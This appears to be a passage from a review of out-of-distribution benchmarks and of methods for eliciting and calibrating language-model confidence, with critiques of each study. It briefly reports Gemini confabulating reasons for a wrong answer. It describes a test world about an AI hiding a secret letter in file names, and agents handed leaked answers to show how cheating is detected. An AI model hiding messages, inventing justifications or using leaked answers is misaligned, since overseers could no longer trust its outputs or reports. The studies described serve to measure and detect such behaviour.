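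The researchers also suspect that models use the background still visible between the stickers. LAION-C distorts the pictures but keeps their original backgrounds, and most of the models had trained on ImageNet, where the same backgrounds appear with the same objects. A model that identifies a fish by the water around it is still scored as correct. LAION-C is therefore a covariate shift that leaves many spurious correlations intact, and a high score on it isn't evidence that a model would do well on a benchmark like Waterbirds.

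There is some support for the idea that models and people use different cues, because they tend to make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with *error consistency*,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were independent. If a person and a model are each right 55% of the time, p_e is 0.505. If they are both right or both wrong on 70% of the pictures, κ is 0.39. Identical errors would give a κ of 1, but the values for models and people reached only about 0.45.

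LAION-C doesn't test uncertainty. The researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini to guess when unsure. When asked for reasons, Gemini sometimes gave detailed ones for a wrong answer. For example, it described the head, front legs and fur of a dog in a mosaic that showed a fish.

### OODBench

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) look for unfamiliar cases in ordinary photographs and street scenes. They define these as objects that have little to do with the main subject of a picture or that appear in an unusual form. Their benchmark, *OODBench*, uses pictures with known contents from four public datasets. They ask a model whether a picture contains a certain object and also ask the opposite question, so a model that always says yes is right half the time.

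To find such cases without knowing a model's training data, the researchers use two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which score how well an object's name fits a picture. A scoring model flags the pair of picture and object if the score is below 0.05 or if another object's name fits better. People then check a sample of the flagged pairs. The benchmark has about 40,000 questions, 22,000 on pairs that only one scoring model flagged and 18,000 on pairs that both flagged. The table gives the accuracy of four of the ten tested models, in percent.

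| Model | Neither flagged | One flagged | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| InternVL2.5 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |

Since guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o's advantage over guessing shrinks from 42 points to 15. The choice of scoring models doesn't seem to matter much. When Lin and colleagues replaced CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other models on one of the datasets, accuracy changed by at most about two points.

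### Unfamiliar or merely hard

These gaps show that the models often miss objects that CLIP and BLIP-2 also match poorly to the picture. It is less clear that the objects are unfamiliar, because the rule about a better-fitting name, as written, flags every object in a picture except the best match. In a photograph of a birthday party, it could flag an ordinary cup at the edge of the table.

Lin and colleagues offer three arguments that the pairs are shifted. First, they examined 50 models whose public training data included COCO, one of the four datasets. They flagged pairs in COCO's training pictures by the same rule, then checked whether any caption or other text in a model's training data mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, they could be confident that the text mentioned the object for no more than 5% of the pairs. Treating the models as independent, they infer that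 at least 89% of comparable models would pass this test. But 13 of the 50 are different sizes of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, so the evidence is weaker than 50 independent models would provide.

This result also shows how unusual their definition of shift is. The models had trained on COCO pictures, and only the names of certain objects were missing from the accompanying text. The benchmark's pictures come from COCO's validation set, and Lin and colleagues report that the flagged pairs there follow nearly the same distribution as those in the training set. A flagged pair is therefore better described as a rare kind of question about a picture similar to those the models trained on.

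The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini are secret, so for these models the second argument relies on how they behave. Both did significantly worse on the flagged pairs, with drops similar to those of two InternVL models. But the flagged pairs could also be harder questions, which could lower every model's accuracy by a similar amount, so the drops can't show that the pairs were missing from the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini.

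The third argument is based on comparing the flagged pairs with deliberately hard ones. Lin and colleagues used YOLOv8, a program that locates objects, to find the COCO objects it was least certain about. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to ordinary pairs.

| Model | Drop on hard pairs | Drop on flagged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6.0 | 25.1 |
| InternVL2 | 7.7 | 27.7 |
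| GPT-4o | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 24.9 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 33.2 | 15.5 |

The models that handle YOLOv8's hard cases best tend to lose most on the flagged pairs, and only 206 pairs, about 4% of the flagged ones, are in both sets. Lin and colleagues conclude that their pairs are out of distribution and not just hard. The comparison shows that the flagged pairs differ from the pairs that are hard for YOLOv8, but they could still be hard in another way, for example because the object is irrelevant to the scene and easy to overlook.

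When the researchers asked Gemini to work step by step, its accuracy on the pairs that both scoring models had flagged rose from 63.5% to 73.5%. A new instruction adds nothing to what a model learned in training, so at least some of the errors probably came from how Gemini approached the question, which suggests that it overlooked something. The same instruction made GPT-4o worse, even on ordinary pairs, where its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.1%.

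An experiment like the one in LAION-C would be more informative. Lin and colleagues have already flagged pairs in COCO's training pictures, so they could train a model on those pairs and see how much of the gap disappears. It would also help to know how often people miss the same objects when they look only briefly.

Neither benchmark is a good guide to current systems. The closed models tested on LAION-C, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and the GPT-4o tested on OODBench is from the same generation. Newer models may do much better, but a higher score could reflect either better generalisation or training on the benchmark images, which are public. Li and colleagues recognise this risk and ask developers not to train on LAION-C.

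## Language models: unfamiliar problems and stated confidence

Public text benchmarks raise the same doubt as public image benchmarks. People copy exam questions and their answers into web pages, forum posts and other datasets, and language models train on these. When a model solves a published problem, its developers often can't tell whether it worked out the answer or recalled it from training.

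### New problems of the same kind

The simplest remedy is to write new problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues built GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to lose more, which suggests they had memorised part of it. Many leading models of the time lost little. A new set can also be slightly harder by accident, as with the rebuilt image test sets, so a small drop doesn't prove memorisation.

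GSM1k is still a matched test because it measures only whether a model can do more school arithmetic. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that such tests are no longer enough for models trained by reinforcement learning, where a model tries each problem several times and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more likely.

Chen and colleagues trained one version of each of several small open Qwen2.5 models on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then tested both versions on the test problems. The table gives the accuracy of the seven-billion-parameter model, in percent.

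| Benchmark | Before this training | After training on the training problems | After training on the test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the test itself gave almost no advantage. With ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to copy given answers, the advantage was large. On MATH, the version that trained on the test problems got 64.2%, and the one that trained on worked solutions to the training problems got 42.0%. (Both did worse than the original model, so this was not a good way to train it.)

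Chen and colleagues conclude that testing on unseen problems no longer adequately measures generalisation. The results support the narrower claim that a test can't show whether an improvement extends to other kinds of problem if training on the test questions gives no advantage. The model trained on MATH's test problems still got a quarter of them wrong, so it evidently didn't memorise the answers during reinforcement learning. It may have learned to make better use of skills it already had, which would help equally on seen and unseen problems of the same kind and would count as good generalisation to matched data.

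### Problems sorted by distance

To find out, Chen and colleagues pooled 44,785 problems from these benchmarks and used a language model to turn each into an embedding, so that problems with similar meanings lay close together. They grouped the embeddings into clusters and trained on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster. They then sorted the remaining problems into five groups by their distance from that centre and drew 80 test problems from each. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the same model before this training.

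| Distance from the training problems | Change, 3B model (points) | Change, 7B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Comparing each model with its earlier version is sensible. If the distant problems are harder, or if Qwen2.5's web training data already included some of them, this should affect both versions about equally.

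The losses in the last row are weak evidence, though. With 80 problems, losses of 2.5 and 3.75 points amount to two and three problems, and the comparison has no margins of error. If training changed the result on eight of the 80 problems, chance alone would typically move the score up or down by about 3.5 points. The steady decline over all five groups is more convincing, although both models presumably faced the same 400 problems. It is fairly safe to say that the benefit shrank to roughly nothing on the most distant problems, but not that the training did harm there.

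HeadQA's healthcare questions differ from mathematics in both subject and form of answer, so the farthest group may be unfamiliar in more than one way. The distance is also measured from 2,000 selected problems, not from all of Qwen2.5's original training data.

In another test, Chen and colleagues changed the rules of mathematics within the problem, for example by putting addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The 7B model's accuracy was 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. This resembles a conditional shift, except that the problem states the new rule. In the example the researchers analyse, the model still used the usual order of operations. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop. The scores are only for models after reinforcement learning, so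 they don't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

### ARC-AGI-3

Designers can also invent tasks meant to be unlike anything in the training data. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The official scores come from a "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but does run on companies' models.

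According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score at the benchmark's release in March 2026 was 0.50%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The March score was good evidence that the models of that month couldn't handle this kind of task, but it is very weak evidence about the models of September. Treating it as a lasting limit would have been wrong within half a year.

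The rise is harder to interpret. Models may have become better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general. But the release made the format public, so developers may instead have trained them on many similar games. After such training, the official games would still be new to the model, but only in the way that another photograph of a cat is new to an image classifier. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and outsiders don't know what the companies trained on. A better check would be a different kind of task that no developer had prepared for, though it would work only once or twice before developers began to prepare for that too.

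The 62.7% also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. That score comes from the standard harness ARC Prize uses to compare companies. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with a harness that includes OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. A developer who builds a different harness can't count on either score.

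### Ways to obtain a confidence

None of these tests records whether a model was less confident about the problems it failed. An image classifier produces a probability for each class, but a language model produces text, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, describe several families of methods for getting a confidence from it, including these:

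- *Token probabilities* combine the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote.
- *Agreement* is the share of repeated answers to the same question that match.
- *Stated confidence* is the percentage the model gives when someone asks how likely its answer is to be right.

Token probabilities are suited to measuring confidence in short answers. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.99, their product is 0.06 after 286 tokens and about 3 in 100 billion after 2,400, whether or not the answer is right. Averaging the probabilities avoids this, but the average then depends mostly on words that don't matter to whether the answer is right.

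A confidence can also refer to either a model's success rate on a problem or the correctness of a single answer, as Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Suppose a model solves a problem in seven attempts out of ten. A developer who is deciding whether to give the model the problem, or how many attempts to pay for, wants the success rate, 0.7. A reader with one finished answer wants to know whether that answer is right. A confidence of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 when compared with the correctness of single answers, and 0 when compared with the success rate. The difference comes entirely from the randomness of the answers. Researchers who report a Brier score therefore have to state which comparison they made.

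### Long answers to scientific questions

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared such methods on 685,000 answers from up to 20 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions range from simple factual ones to the expert-level science questions in GPQA. The researchers used 250 questions from each dataset and generated ten answers to every prompt, so there are far fewer questions than answers.

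Only agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high percentages and was unrelated to accuracy in models with ordinary instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests.

Token probabilities failed for a related reason. When Müller and colleagues asked models to choose a letter from A to D, many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether it was right or wrong. Temperature scaling can lower all the confidences, but it can't restore the lost difference between right and wrong answers. Results for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, varied by company. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept a useful spread of probabilities, while gpt-oss and Magistral didn't. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't test it.

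The benchmark compares easy datasets with hard ones, not training data with shifted data. Token probabilities were clearly less well calibrated on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on factual ones. A developer who had checked calibration only on factual questions would have been too optimistic about the reasoning questions.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Stated confidence can improve a lot if developers train it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to give one percentage before working on a problem and another after answering. The target for the first percentage is the share of the model's attempts that solve the problem, and the target for the second is 1 if this particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each percentage, the reward is

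1 − (stated confidence − target)².

The model also earns a reward for right answers. Without it, training could favour wrong answers with a low confidence.

All the training problems were mathematical. Finlay and colleagues tested the second percentage on GPQA, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and on SimpleQA, whose questions the models nearly always got wrong. These subjects differ from those in the confidence training, but not necessarily from those in the models' original training on general text. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 30-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training. The model gives its confidence only before the answer in CoCA-lite, and only after it in COREA-lite.

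| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.023 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.756 |
| COREA-lite | 0.039 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.492 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |
| *Accuracy with CALIBER* | *82%* | *58%* | *57%* | *5%* |

The model rewarded only for right answers got about 5% of SimpleQA's questions right and had an ECE of 0.942, so its stated confidence must have averaged about 99%. Confidence training on mathematics carried over only partly to other subjects. The CALIBER model's stated confidence on SimpleQA still averaged about 45%.

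CoCA-lite was much worse than CALIBER and COREA-lite on GPQA and SimpleQA, although the mathematics column alone would have made it look as good as CALIBER and better than COREA-lite. Its AUROC for error detection on mathematics was 0.508, close to chance, which suggests that it gave nearly the same confidence for every problem. Near-constant confidence, like Pavlovic's "cat, 0.7" forecast, gives a low ECE as long as accuracy stays the same. A second score on the matched data would have exposed the weakness without any shifted questions.

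Matched scores were less useful as a warning in an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter model. Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets of the two percentages, so that the percentage before the answer had to predict the result of a single attempt. On mathematics, the swapped version had a slightly better ECE (0.024 against 0.028) and a slightly better Brier score, and only its AUROC was a little lower. Its ECE was worse on every other subject, including SimpleQA, where it was 0.529 against 0.296.

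Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its ECE and AUROC on the same mathematics questions they used for the reported results, which makes the matched scores look too good. Their GPQA test has only 198 questions, so the measured accuracy alone could easily be off by three points. The 0.025 in the table may therefore be partly luck, although the lead over CoCA-lite is too large to be explained that way.

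### Learning from pairs of answers

Agreement needs no training, but it takes a lot of compute if every question requires dozens of answers. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found a way to use it with fewer answers. They generate two answers to each of a few hundred questions, without knowing the right answers, and record whether the two agree. If 100 of the questions have an average token probability near 0.9, and the two answers agree on 70 of them, the method turns a token probability near 0.9 into a confidence of 70%. When the model is in use, one answer per question is enough.

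The method has a guarantee for matched data. With enough questions, its confidence approaches the average rate of agreement. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, however, so at each level of confidence

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement|.

The guarantee limits only the first term on the right. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its agreement is perfect and the second term is 1.

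Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One version of the method corrects token probabilities, as in the example. Another first learns a new score from the language model's internal activations and then corrects that score. For the shift tests, they fitted the correction on some languages and tested it on others, or did the same with datasets. The table gives the average calibration error. Each column covers a different mix of tasks, so figures are comparable only within a column.

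| Confidence | Matched data | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Corrected token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Corrected learned score | 0.083 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 other answers | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Corrected token probabilities had the lowest error on matched data, but the learned score did better under all three shifts. In the shift between mathematics datasets, corrected token probabilities did worse than uncorrected ones. Temperature scaling similarly did worse than no correction on the advertisement data of Ovadia and colleagues.

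Measuring confidence by agreement with 100 other answers worked best under every shift. This is probably because the method isn't fitted to earlier data, so it has no correction that could go out of date. It can still fail if agreement follows accuracy less closely on the new questions.

### Questions with several right answers

One such change is from questions with a single right answer to questions with several. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might output "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. Every answer would be right, but two answers would match only half the time.

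Goloburda and colleagues prepared 539 questions in three versions, with one right answer, several, or too little information to answer. They compared 16 uncertainty estimation methods on four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Their score, the *prediction rejection ratio*, is 1 if discarding the least confident answers removes errors as fast as possible, and 0 if it works no better than discarding answers at random.

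| Method | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (product) | 0.580 | 0.417 |
| Agreement | 0.511 | 0.386 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 methods did worse on questions with several right answers, and stated confidence fell from second best to worst. Benchmarks mostly use questions with one right answer because such questions are easy to mark, so their rankings may be a poor guide to everyday requests such as "suggest a name" or "give me an example".

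Stated confidence also did much better on single-answer questions here than in Müller and colleagues' benchmark. One reason may be that the questions here were short and factual, since a long calculation gives a model more chances to make an error that its final percentage doesn't reflect.

### Conformal prediction when the model's settings change

In all these experiments, the questions change and the model stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) instead kept the questions and the trained model fixed and changed two settings that companies often adjust. One is *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other is the temperature, which temperature scaling also uses to make probabilities more or less extreme.

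For a multiple-choice question, conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of an interval. In the version used here, the set contains every answer whose probability is above a threshold, which the developers choose so that 90% of the right answers in the calibration data are above it. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so the set contains the first two. Halving the temperature changes the probabilities to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The order is the same, but the set now contains only the first answer, so it misses the right answer if that was the second.

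Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight open models with up to about seven billion parameters under 12 combinations of settings. In the main experiment, the deployed models ran at a temperature of 0.5 with the coarsest quantization. When they were calibrated under the same settings, average coverage on the difficult MMLU-Pro questions was 0.902, almost exactly the target. When they were calibrated under the other 11 combinations, average coverage was 0.639, or 0.508 if only the worst combination for each model is counted.

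These figures describe a rather unfavourable case. Nine of the 11 other combinations have a different temperature, always higher than 0.5, so the error in the threshold tends to go in the harmful direction. Mean coverage with mismatched settings was 0.842 when averaged over all four temperatures for the models in use. The effect also varied a lot between datasets and was small on one.

A developer who controls the settings can recalibrate after every change. Customers who use a model over the internet may not know that the provider has changed anything. For them, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every plausible combination of settings and using the most cautious threshold. This restored coverage in nearly every case but produced larger sets. It also requires access to the model under all those settings, which these customers seldom have.

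### Questions with known probabilities

The confidence studies described so far leave out the most capable models. CALIBER, the agreement method and the conformal audit cover open models with at most 30 billion parameters, Müller and colleagues go up to 70 billion, and GPT-4.1 is no longer current. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes recent models from leading companies and also addresses a weakness in how everyone measures confidence.

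In real data, each case happens only once. If a model assigns a company a 70% chance of defaulting and the company defaults, nobody can tell whether the right figure was 70% or 95%. ECE measures only averages over groups of cases. Part of a Brier score comes from chance in the outcomes, and the size of that part is unknown in real data, so a poor score can mean either a poor forecaster or an unpredictable task.

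Dai and colleagues therefore invented three small worlds whose rules they know completely. The models read short memos and estimate the chance that a journal will accept a paper, that a company will default, or that an AI system has hidden a secret letter in a file name.

In the file-name world, the system hides the letter in half of the cases. For an error report, it puts the secret letter in the 13th place of a random 16-letter code. In one memo, the secret letter is somewhere from a to h, and the 13th letter of the code is h. If the system hid the letter, the chance of an h there is 1 in 8. If it didn't, the chance is 1 in 26. The true probability that it hid the letter is therefore

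(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.765.

The memo doesn't explain the rule, so models have to infer it from other memos with known outcomes.

The benchmark scores a stated probability q against the true probability p by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For this memo, an answer of 0.765 scores 0, an answer of 0.5 scores 0.15, and an answer of 0.99 scores 0.55. Luck in the outcomes does not affect the score.

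Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, giving each 25 example memos. GPT-5.6 Terra was closest to the true probabilities for journal decisions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was closest in the other two worlds. Half of the models are "decision models", which specialise in giving probabilities, and these mostly offered the best accuracy for their price.

More examples did not always help. For journal decisions, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence worsened from 0.199 without examples to 0.411 with 50, while that of Jev, a decision model, improved from 0.248 to 0.203. Luna's results varied a lot between runs, but developers can't assume that adding matched examples to a prompt will improve the probabilities.

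Known probabilities also let researchers test the measures themselves. Dai and colleagues calculated a calibration error over many subgroups for a forecaster that always stated the true probability. The estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried because of chance in the outcomes. A small measured calibration error therefore does not prove that a model is miscalibrated.

The benchmark can also reveal leaked answers, because the best possible accuracy without them is known. At the medium level of the file-name world, it is 92.6% from the memo alone. Dai and colleagues deliberately gave some AI agents access to the answers to 500 test cases. Those agents could score 100%, which an agent predicting only from the memo would almost never do. The best possible accuracy on an ordinary benchmark isn't known, so a perfect score there could be real.

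ProbabilityBench draws its example memos and test cases from the same world, so its results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are for matched data. The worlds would suit a test of shift, because a researcher could change a rule after the examples and still know every true probability. Such a test could show whether the confidence of current frontier models weakens under shift as it does in the smaller models.
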